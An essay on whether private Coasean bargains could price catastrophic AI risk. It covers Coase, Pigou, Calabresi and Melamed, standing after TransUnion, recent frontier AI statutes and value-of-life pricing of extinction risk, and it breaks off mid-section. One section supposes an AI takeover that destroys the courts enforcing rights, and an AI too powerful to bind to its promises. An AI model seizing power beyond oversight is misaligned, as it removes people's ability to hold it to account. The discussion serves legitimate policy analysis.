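# Can Coasean bargaining price catastrophic AI risk?

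## What a Coasean bargain is and when it works

A Coasean bargain is a voluntary deal, with payment, between those who cause a harm and those who bear it. For example, a factory might pay its neighbours to put up with smoke, or the neighbours might pay the factory to fit a filter, and no regulator sets the price. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The bargain is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who set out the idea in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

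Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The companies that build the most capable systems impose some of that risk on people who have no say in it. Proposals to let private deals settle how much risk these companies may impose, and at what price, rely on Coase's argument, which holds only under certain conditions.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

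The older treatment of externalities comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he observed that industrialists consider the private return on their operations, not the social return. Where the two differ, self-interest leads to too much of the harmful activity, and the state can correct this with a tax. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021), a survey of experiments and real cases, quotes a passage in which he held that one rate of tax would have the best effect for each such industry. In the usual textbook version, that rate equals the harm done by one more unit of the activity, so a factory takes the damage into account in its decisions.

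Coase argued that restraining A from harming B harms A, so the question is which of the two should be allowed to harm the other, not just how to restrain A. His example was a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy an extra $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns more than $3 beyond its other costs. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law changes only who pays.

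Coase also used the farm to show that the victim may have the cheapest way to avoid the harm. If a tract earns the farmer a net $2 and the cattle do $3 of damage there, both men gain when the cattle-raiser pays him between $2 and $3 to leave it unplanted. Nobody can move out of the way of human extinction, so this half of the argument has little relevance to AI. The other half is more relevant, because delaying or cancelling a release imposes real losses on a developer and its customers.

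### One developer and one neighbour

Suppose a developer gains 100 from releasing a system, and the release puts an expected harm of 60 on a single neighbour. (Expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so 60 might be a 1% chance of losing 6,000.) A safeguard that costs 40 removes the harm. The combined gain for the two is 0 with no release, 100 − 60 = 40 with a release and no safeguard, and 100 − 40 = 60 with a release and the safeguard. The last outcome is efficient because no change from it would benefit one of them by more than it harms the other.

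The legal right that a bargain starts from is the entitlement. Give it first to the neighbour, as a right to be free of the harm. The developer can buy the neighbour's acceptance for at least 60 or buy the safeguard for 40, and it buys the safeguard. Now give the developer the right to release as it likes. Left alone it would skip the safeguard and keep the whole 100. But the neighbour would pay up to 60 to be rid of the harm, and the developer will fit the safeguard for anything above 40, so they settle somewhere in between. At a price of 50 the results are these:

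| | Neighbour holds the right | Developer holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard adopted? | Yes | Yes |
| Who bears its cost | Developer | Neighbour |
| Developer ends with | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 40 + 50 = 110 |
| Neighbour ends with | 0 | −50 |
| Together | 60 | 60 |

The neighbour cares a good deal about which column applies, and Coase's claim does not deny it. An efficient outcome also need not be a safe one. If the safeguard costs 70, nobody adopts it under either rule. A developer who is liable for the harm pays the neighbour 60 and releases anyway, while a neighbour without the right offers at most 60, which doesn't cover the safeguard. If the harm rises to 120 and the safeguard costs 130, the release does not happen under either rule, because the developer could offer at most 100 for consent and a neighbour without the right would pay more than 100 to stop it.

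### What the result needs

The Coase theorem is the claim that when rights are clear and bargaining is costless, private deals reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at first. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), a history of the idea and the disputes over it, separates this into two claims. The first is that the outcome is efficient. The second, which needs stronger assumptions, is that the outcome is the same no matter who starts with the rights.

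Both sides have to know who holds the right, and a court has to enforce it. If the developer and the neighbour each believe the law is on their side, each waits for the other to pay. Deryugina and colleagues reviewed prominent American pollution cases and found that disputes over whether the polluter had the right to pollute were a major reason parties went to court instead of striking a deal.

Bargaining also has to cost little. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal. When the developer holds the right, the deal in the example creates a gain of 20 to share (60 of harm avoided, less 40 for the safeguard). If the deal costs 25 to arrange, it does not happen, the safeguard is not installed, and the two end up with 40 between them instead of 60. When the neighbour holds an enforceable right, the developer buys the safeguard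 anyway. So when bargaining is costly, who holds the right at the start can decide whether anyone takes the precaution.

Bargaining also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Deryugina and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva that the theorem holds in general only for two parties. With more, people can wait for others to pay (free riding) or refuse their consent to get a better price (holding out). Deryugina and colleagues' most telling evidence comes from American oil companies that drew on a shared field. Groups of four or five could negotiate an agreement, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and groups of more than twelve agreed on nothing. Larger deals do occur. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its coal plant, and all 221 residents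 left. But that was one company buying from one town whose lawyers had threatened to sue, and because the company was the only buyer, the price may not have been efficient.

Bargaining can also fail when only a few parties are involved. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider of a language model that bargains over access fees with several firms building products on it. The provider pays for safety training before negotiating the fees, and it may spend too little because the fees give it only part of the gain from that spending. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and not catastrophic risk. Every harmed firm in the model already has a contract with the provider, whereas most people exposed to catastrophic risk do not.

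Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the neighbour does not know that the safeguard costs 40, guesses that 30 would cover it, and offers 30. The developer refuses, the neighbour takes the refusal for a bluff, and a worthwhile deal fails. Medema reports Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when both sides of a trade in an indivisible good hold private information, bargaining cannot be relied on to reach the efficient outcome. Later work by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page found that polluters who hold the right pollute too much, and victims who hold it secure too much abatement.

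Laboratory results fit this pattern. In an experiment described by Deryugina and colleagues, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer (1982) put people in groups of two or three and let one or two "controllers" in each group choose everyone's payoffs. The others could offer the controllers money to choose differently, and the experimenter enforced any agreement. With a single controller and payoffs known to all, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower with limited information and joint controllers. Later experimenters found that the result can hold with larger groups and uncertain payoffs, though laboratory groups are still much smaller than a town.

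Economists disagree about whether ignorance and bluffing count as transaction costs. If transaction costs include only meetings, paperwork and enforcement, the Coase theorem is false, because bluffing can make a negotiation fail even when it costs nothing to hold. If they also include every cost of information, the theorem is true, but critics complain that it is then true almost by definition. Medema uses the broad meaning and accepts its implication that everyone must know everything relevant about everyone else. Anyone who argues that low negotiation costs are enough to make Coase's result hold is using the narrow meaning, under which bluffing can still prevent that result.

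Finally, people must be able to make the payments, and the payments must not change what they want. If the neighbour owns only 30, that is too little to persuade a developer with the right to release to fit the safeguard, whereas a developer who has to respect the neighbour's right will fit it. A farmer can borrow against the crop he saves, but someone protecting her own life has no such asset. Medema's version of the theorem therefore excludes cases where a person's wealth limits how strongly she can express what she values. People may also demand more to give up a right than they would pay to obtain it. The parties can then still reach an efficient outcome, but which one depends on who started with the right.

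### How an argument became a theorem

In 1959 Coase submitted a paper on the allocation of radio frequencies to the *Journal of Law and Economics*. Its editor, Aaron Director, thought part of the paper was mistaken because he believed that producers who do not pay for the harm they cause will produce too much. Coase refused to cut the passage and defended it one evening at Director's house in Chicago, before an audience that included Milton Friedman and George Stigler. In Stigler's telling, the vote was twenty for Pigou and one for Coase at the start of the evening, and all twenty-one for Coase by the end. Medema, who read the correspondence, reports that nobody actually voted, though Coase thought the story caught the flavour of the evening. Director urged Coase to write up the argument at length, which led to *The Problem of Social Cost*.

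Stigler's 1966 textbook, *The Theory of Price*, introduced "the Coase theorem" as the claim that private and social costs will be equal under perfect competition, with no explicit mention of rights or transaction costs. The bargaining result fills only 14 of the 44 pages in Coase's original article, by Medema's count. Coase meant the result as a useful fiction. It implied that Pigou's taxes would be unnecessary in the frictionless world that economists then assumed, so the case for or against them had to depend on the frictions.

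Coase called the assumption of costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption". To make a deal, people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them so and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and inspect whether the other side keeps to it. He wrote that these operations often cost enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go ahead. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to do better than bargaining when a harm affects a great many people, as factory smoke normally does, although he also believed that economists tended to overrate regulation. Medema concludes that no policy problem meets the theorem's assumptions and that the theorem should be used as a benchmark. A proposed bargain can then be judged by checking each condition for a reason the deal might fail.

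### Catastrophic AI risk as an externality

A developer that releases a dangerous system collects the revenue and the lead over its rivals, but if the system contributes to a catastrophe, the loss falls on everyone. If all eight billion people are at risk, the staff of a 10,000-person company make up one in 800,000 of the lives at stake. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the Pigouvian argument that firms capture the private gains of frontier development, while the costs of catastrophic risk are not priced into their decisions to scale up and release systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same mismatch among market failures and adds that a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated the public as most vulnerable and developers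 as among those mainly responsible for prevention. Even assuming that companies and governments took all cost-effective measures, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 risks. These are judgments, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that developers do not already take this cost into account.

Developers would also suffer in an AI catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which disaster strikes all the competitors alike, unlike an ordinary externality, which harms only third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof (too poor to pay for the harm they may cause, and so not deterred by liability), and warns that one AI disaster could devastate the entire sector. Both points narrow the gap between a developer's own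 losses and the total harm, especially for accidents the company would survive to pay for, but they do not close it for the worst cases. If the expected harm of 60 in the earlier example fell evenly on eight billion people, the 10,000 inside the company would together bear only 0.000075, while the safeguard would cost 40. A developer whose staff care about strangers, or fear the end of their own company, will give the harm more weight than that, but nothing in the market makes them weigh all of it, and nobody could sue them after an extinction.

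With one neighbour, a conversation might settle the matter. With the whole world on the other side, a proposed deal has to answer these questions:

1. Who holds the right at the start: the developer, to impose the risk, or the public, to be free of it?
2. What price could the two sides agree on, and who has the money to pay it?
3. How would anyone reach billions of people and bargain with them, and could AI agents make that cheap?
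4. If the public pays for safety, why would any one person contribute?
5. If developers must buy consent, what happens when some people will not sell?
6. Who speaks for people not yet born?
7. Could a few developers or governments strike a bargain among themselves, and would they keep to it?
8. If no bargain is possible, what should set the level of risk instead?

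## Deciding who holds the right

Before developers and the public can bargain over AI risk, somebody has to decide who holds the right. In most disputes, a legislature or a court does this. If developers have the right to impose the risk, the public must pay them to reduce it. If people have the right to refuse the risk, developers must buy their consent. The two sides could trade under either rule.

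### Ways of protecting a right

The usual scheme comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972). *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* separates the question of who holds a right from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right unless its holder agrees to sell at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying a price that a court or another arm of the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienable right is one the holder may not sell, at least under some conditions. One house can have all three kinds of protection. A buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house for a road at an official valuation, and a sale that the owner signs while drunk is void.

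Calabresi and Melamed applied the scheme to a polluter and his neighbour and noticed that legal writers had overlooked one possible rule, under which the neighbour may stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter. The table applies their rules to a frontier training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model at the limit of current capabilities.

| Who holds the right | Protection | What it means for a training run |
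|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Property rule | The developer may not start until every exposed person has agreed, each at a price he or she accepts |
| People at risk | Liability rule | The developer may start without asking, but pays compensation at an official figure |
| Developer | Property rule | The developer may start as it likes, and anyone who wants it to stop must pay what it asks |
| Developer | Liability rule | The public, in practice through a government, may stop the run but must compensate the developer at an official figure |
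| People at risk | Inalienable | Nobody may start a run above a fixed level of risk, even if everyone exposed consents |

Coasean bargaining happens under the two property rules, because only those rules let the parties set the price themselves. Calabresi and Melamed use an invented tract of land, Guidacres, to explain why the law sometimes departs from property rules. A thousand people own it in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, yet the sale may fail because some owners hold out for more or some townspeople pretend not to care about parks to avoid paying. If the state sets the price and taxes the town to pay it, the park gets built. But an owner who truly values his parcel at $12,000 still gets only the official price.

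Calabresi and Melamed ask why a thief should not just pay for what he takes, as a careless driver pays for the harm he causes. They answer that the driver could not have negotiated beforehand because he didn't know whom he would hit, while the thief knew whom he was robbing and could have made an offer. If thieves only had to pay market value, they could turn any property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds a punishment.

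Like a polluter, an AI developer knows what it is about to do and who is exposed, which for the worst risks is everyone, but like a driver, it does not know whether anyone will be harmed. Calabresi and Melamed tend to favour liability rules when too many people are involved to negotiate and it is unclear which side can avoid the harm at lower cost. However, a liability rule needs a credible estimate of the harm and survivors to compensate. Calabresi and Melamed also thought that rights over one's own body come close to those the law forbids selling at all.

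### When bargaining cannot correct a wrong assignment

If bargaining were easy, it would correct a legislature's mistake about who should hold the right. Calabresi and Melamed consider one polluter with 10,000 neighbours. If a court bans the pollution, the ban will probably stand even where the right to pollute is worth more than clean air, because the polluter cannot buy out everyone. If the court allows the pollution, it will probably continue even where it does more harm than good. Catastrophic AI risk affects eight billion people, so whoever first assigns the right will very likely decide the outcome.

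For such cases Calabresi and Melamed recommend putting the cost on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. That favours giving the right to the public, because a developer can test, delay or cancel a model, whereas an ordinary person can do almost nothing to reduce her own exposure. But cancelling a model also destroys whatever good it would have done, so avoiding the harm this way is cheap only if that loss is small. When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, they would give the right to whichever side the other could more easily buy it from. This gives no clear answer for AI, since the public would struggle with free riders if it had to buy the right, and the developer would struggle with holdouts.

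They offer several reasons for making a right inalienable, and three of them bear on catastrophic risk. A sale may hurt so many third parties that no buyer could afford to compensate them all, in which case a ban avoids the need to work out the price. There may be no way to measure the harm in money that people would accept as objective. And future generations may inherit an environment they cannot repair. The first reason assumes that the harm plainly outweighs the gain, which a person who expects very large benefits from advanced AI would dispute.

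### Suing over a risk before anyone is hurt

In the United States, a developer does not normally need the consent of the people a model might endanger, and anyone the model injures can sue afterwards. Whether people can sue earlier, over exposure to the risk, depends largely on the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In that case, the credit reporting company TransUnion had sold businesses an alert that flagged any customer whose first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,300.

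During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of those people to other businesses. By five votes to four, the Court held that these 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the alerts, because they had suffered the concrete injury that a person needs in order to sue in federal court. The other 6,332 did not have standing, although each of their files contained a false alert that might have gone out at any time. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and cannot sue over the danger because she arrives safely.

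The Court treated requests to stop a danger differently from claims for money. A person exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction, a court order to prevent it, at least if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This route would be hard to use against AI companies. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that a particular company's training run meets that standard, while experts disagree widely about the danger. They would also have to identify a law that the run breaks, since standing only allows them to bring the case. And the injury must be both concrete and particular to the person suing, which is hard to show for a risk that everyone on Earth shares.

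Congress could not easily fill the gap by creating a personal right. The majority imagined a statute that gave every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that broke a pollution law, and concluded that people the pollution had not harmed still could not sue in federal court. A statute that gave every American a right to be free of AI risk, with damages for exposure alone, would probably meet the same objection. But the Court did not decide whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as an injury, and state courts apply their own standing rules. The decision also does not limit what Congress may prohibit, so federal officials could enforce a ban on training without consent even if private citizens could not.

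TransUnion persuaded the Court that time will show whether a risk turns into harm, and that the harm, if it comes, is what should be compensated. That approach works for a false credit alert and, up to the limit of what the company can pay, for an AI disaster that leaves survivors. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, so a right to damages that begins only at the injury protects nobody from it.

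### What the new AI statutes add

Legislators in Europe and three American states have passed laws that impose disclosure, audit and safety duties on developers of the most capable models. None of these laws gives members of the public a sellable or waivable right to be free of the risk.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on safety. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties and can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. A person who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority, but the Act does not require providers to get the consent of the people exposed to the risk before releasing a model.

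California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the law firm McDermott gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315 in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party, beginning in 2028.

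The law firm Wilson Sonsini found small differences between the states in who may sue. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California has no such express bar, but only its attorney general can seek civil penalties, and covered employees can sue employers that retaliate against them for whistleblowing. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, members of the public in New York will be able to report safety incidents to the state, but only the attorney general can act on a violation.

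The penalties punish developers for breaking the acts' rules, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, rather than charging them for the risk they impose. Developers pay them to the state. In Illinois, as in New York, they run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that meets its duties of disclosure, audit and reporting owes the people it endangers nothing under these acts, however large the remaining risk. The New York legislature described its aim as transparency and added that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

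These laws don't settle who should pay whom, but they could still make bargaining easier, since the public would learn more from audits and incident reports about what it is being asked to accept.

In practice, a developer that follows these rules may impose the risk, and people acquire a claim if it injures them. The developer's right is weaker than the property rule in the table, because none of these laws guarantees that a company may keep training larger models, and a legislature could forbid the next run. People who hope to secure restraint by voting have little reason to pay for it, and companies have little reason to buy consent that the law does not require.

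### Developers and victims under different courts

Fewer than one person in twenty lives in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. The laws do much less for people who live elsewhere. A resident of Lagos, for example, cannot vote for Illinois legislators, and it is not the state attorney general's job to represent her.

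Suppose Nigeria gave its citizens a right to refuse AI risk. A Californian developer with no property in Nigeria could ignore that right unless an American court agreed to enforce a Nigerian judgment, or unless losing Nigerian customers hurt the company enough to make it negotiate. The developer could also point out that its own government lets it train without asking. Calabresi and Melamed's scheme assumes a state that can decide between two of its own residents. No such authority exists for all the countries exposed to an AI catastrophe, so a worldwide rule on who holds the right to begin with would need a treaty or something like one.

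### Why the starting point can change the outcome

Coase's cattle-raiser and farmer were arguing over $3 of crops, so neither man's wealth limited what he could offer. But a person can pay no more to avoid a risk of death than she owns or can borrow. She may demand far more than that to accept the risk, or refuse any sum.

Suppose a training run is worth 100 to a developer. The people at risk can spare 30 between them, but they would not accept the risk for less than 500. Everyone is honest and bargaining costs nothing. The result depends on whether a safeguard exists that removes the risk, and on what it costs:

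| Safeguard | People hold the right | Developer holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20 | Run with safeguard | Run with safeguard |
| Costs 60 | Run with safeguard | Run without safeguard |
| None exists | No run | Run goes ahead |

When the safeguard costs 20, the people can afford it, and Coase's result holds. When it costs 60, they cannot, but a developer that needed their consent would buy it and still keep 40. When no safeguard is available, the outcome depends on who holds the right. If the people hold it, they refuse the developer's maximum offer of 100. If the developer holds it, the people cannot raise the 100 it would want for stopping.

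Both outcomes in the last row are efficient. If the run is not happening, starting it would bring the developer 100, which is too little to compensate people who want 500. If the run is happening, stopping it would cost the developer 100, and those people have only 30 to offer. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the general point with a noisy man and his neighbour. Whoever starts with the right is richer and the other is poorer, so the amount of noise they settle on may depend on who starts with it. They add that an efficient outcome is not in any sense better than an inefficient one with a different distribution of wealth. When bargaining costs nothing, a legislature therefore cannot use efficiency to decide whom to favour.

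The effect shrinks if the people at risk can pool their resources. Taxpayers in rich countries could together outbid any single company for many precautions, and a government could buy a pause on their behalf. A poor country, or a group of citizens without a willing government, would still be limited by how much money it could raise.

### Krier's answer: politics, starting from existing law

Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, accepts most of this. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that AI agents could lower transaction costs enough for bargaining to replace much regulation, but he acknowledges that this would not settle who starts with the right. A poor farmer, for example, might sell pollution rights to a rich factory because he needs cash now. Krier therefore calls the first assignment of rights "a constitutional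 choice, not a technicality". He thinks it should start from the many rights that centuries of court decisions have already fixed, and that democratic politics should make any changes, although he finds it slow and captured.

There is a good case for taking existing law as the baseline. People have planned their lives and investments around existing rights, and bargaining would never begin if all of those rights had to be reopened first. Courts have also had a long time to work out who should give way over harms such as a neighbour's noise or a delivery van's fumes. But existing law lets AI developers impose catastrophic risk mostly because nobody has decided otherwise, and the rules of injury and compensation grew up around harms that leave someone alive to sue. Taking that law as the baseline would also mean that the public had to pay developers to reduce the risk, so its protection would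 be limited by what people can pay.

Krier wants the state to prohibit actions that create the worst risks. He writes of a discovery that would let a single actor threaten civilisation, "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, he wants the right to be free of such risks to be inalienable. His examples are malicious actors and man-made pandemics, so it is unclear how he would treat a law-abiding company whose next model has, say, a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. His scheme forbids the training run if that counts as a catastrophic risk, but if it counts as an ordinary hazard, the company may proceed and the public must try to pay it not to. A legislature would have to define the boundary between the two before anyone could make an offer.

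### If the government that enforces the right could fall

Some people who like the Coasean framing think enforcement is a bigger problem than the costs of negotiating. Every right depends on a government that can enforce it, and an AI takeover could destroy that government and seize everything it protected. They think making institutions harder to overthrow is urgent and should come before bargaining.

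Calabresi and Melamed begin from the sound premise that the stronger party wins unless a state decides who prevails and backs its decision. In a footnote, they retell a 1972 newspaper report about Peter Howard, who had killed a member of the Jiga tribe in a car accident in Papua New Guinea. The police told him they could not protect him from the tribe's vengeance, so he paid four bulls and $1,200 for his life. The payment was negotiated, but the threat of death set its terms. Krier likewise says that his system relies on a state that upholds contracts, and he raises a related problem that he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. People who hold political power cannot make a binding promise not to abuse it, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. An AI system, or a company controlling one, would be in the same position if it became stronger than the courts.

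How much this weakens a bargain depends on when each side has to perform. A promise to compensate people after a catastrophe is worthless if the catastrophe destroys the courts, and a developer that understands this has less reason to fear having to pay. Courts can still enforce a deal that requires the developer to pay, or to have its safeguards inspected, before the run starts. A contract to repair a dam above a town works the same way, because the builder has to finish before a flood could destroy the courthouse.

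The objection also applies to taxes, licences and damages awards, which need a functioning government just as contracts do. The possibility of a takeover is therefore no reason to prefer them to a deal, though it is a reason to have precautions in place early, whichever method produces them. It also does not show that enforcement is the deeper weakness, because the governments that could enforce a right to refuse AI risk still exist and have not created one.

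## Setting a price and finding the money

Whichever side holds the right, the two sides need to agree on a price. Economists have a standard method for pricing a small risk of death. For most of the probabilities of AI catastrophe that experts give, this method produces sums far beyond what the leading developers could pay, and it works badly when the risk is large.

### From a small risk to a price

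Suppose 100,000 people own cars with a fault that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay at most $100 for the repair. Together they would pay $10 million, and the repairs would save one life on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the most a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut ($100 ÷ 0.00001), so it doesn't mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million.

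Multiplying that value by the size of another risk gives the price of avoiding it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies use values of around $10 million or more when they write safety rules. At that value, a person would pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000, but it protects a remaining life of perhaps 40 years. Jones suggests that if the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably spend 5–10% of their income each year to avoid it.

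Most people exposed to a catastrophe have much lower incomes than Americans, and so would pay less. Suppose the value of a statistical life averages $1 million across eight billion people. (At Jones's ratio, which values a life at about 180 years of a person's consumption, $1 million corresponds to someone who consumes roughly $5,600 a year.) The price of a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone is then $10,000 per person, and the world price is 8 billion × $1 million × 1% = $80 trillion. If the chance is 0.01%, the price falls to $100 per person, or $0.8 trillion in total.

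Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, both relying on unnamed sources, report revenues that add up to about $135 billion a year before costs. The price of the 1% risk is roughly 600 times that sum, and the price of the 0.01% risk is about six times. Companies can borrow or sell shares against expected profits, so the two might be able to raise six years of revenue, but not 600.

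Under the $1 million average, a developer would also owe a Nigerian a small fraction of what it owes an American for the same danger. Valuing everyone at the American figure avoids that, but it raises the price of the 1% risk to $800 trillion. If each person holds an enforceable right to refuse, nobody has to accept a price set by formula, and a Nigerian may ask for as much as an American.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

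The $100,000 assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones built a model for the more realistic case in which it removes only part. One representative person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. A single extinction risk, δ(*x*), comes at the end of the period and is smaller when *x* is larger. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*,

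where u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment as it gains in extra survival. With *s* as the share of income that goes on safety, Jones rewrites this as

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

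He starts with deliberately low numbers. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by only 0.01% of its current level, the effectiveness is 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

The full model adds assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about $13,400 per American per year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

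Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar of safety work removes, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2% for the risk and none to all for the share of it that could be removed. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. These results count only the interests of people now alive, and giving weight to future people raises the best spending level.

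The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the simulations. Jones's approximate test is that spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline that product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending is one-fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the best amount is zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% and accepts Jones's other assumptions should therefore spend nothing to reduce it, even though the harm would still have a price, $8 trillion in the world example.

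Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity. He sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Covid-19 shows that people will give up this much when they can see a danger, but it is less clear that they would do so for a danger many of them doubt.

The model contains no bargaining, because one person makes all the decisions. It estimates the most that the public should offer if developers hold the right. Money looks much less scarce in that case, since $135 billion is only about half a percent of American GDP. The public would have to offer more than a year's revenue, because developers expect to grow and their customers would lose something too, and it would also have to deal with the other developers. Even so, the public could buy restraint far more easily than developers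 could buy consent.

### Disagreement over the probability

All these prices depend on a probability that nobody can measure. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran its latest survey of people who publish in machine learning, and it published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents who remained after screening gave a median estimate of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

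The spread of estimates matters more than the median for setting a price. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and describes an earlier chart of expert estimates ranging from 0.1% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, the last from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

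The table applies the $1 million average to some of these figures.

| Estimate | Probability | World price | Multiple of the two companies' yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic's figure, for illustration | 0.01% | $0.8 trillion | 6 |
| Lower quartile of researchers | 1% | $80 trillion | 600 |
| Forecasting tournament | 3% | $240 trillion | 1,800 |
| Median researcher | 10% | $800 trillion | 6,000 |
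| Upper quartile of researchers | 25% | $2,000 trillion | 15,000 |

The price based on the median researcher's estimate is a thousand times the price based on the sceptic's. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because they refer to different periods, and some cover only extinction while others include a permanent loss of control. They also describe the risk from AI as a whole, whereas a bargain would require an estimate of the risk that one company adds with one model. For that, the public would depend heavily on what the company chose to reveal.

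When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050, some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

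Two parties to a contract have to agree on one price, and that price depends on the estimated risk. At $1 million a life, it is $160 trillion for a 2% risk and $1,360 trillion for a 17% risk. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that both risks call for much the same policy, cutting the danger by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to act, but it does not help the two parties set a price.

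### Why a large risk may have no price

The multiplication also assumes that a 10% risk is a thousand times as bad as a 0.01% risk. This is a fair approximation for small risks but fails for large ones, because each extra dollar is worth less to a person as she gets richer, and she can spend it only if she survives.

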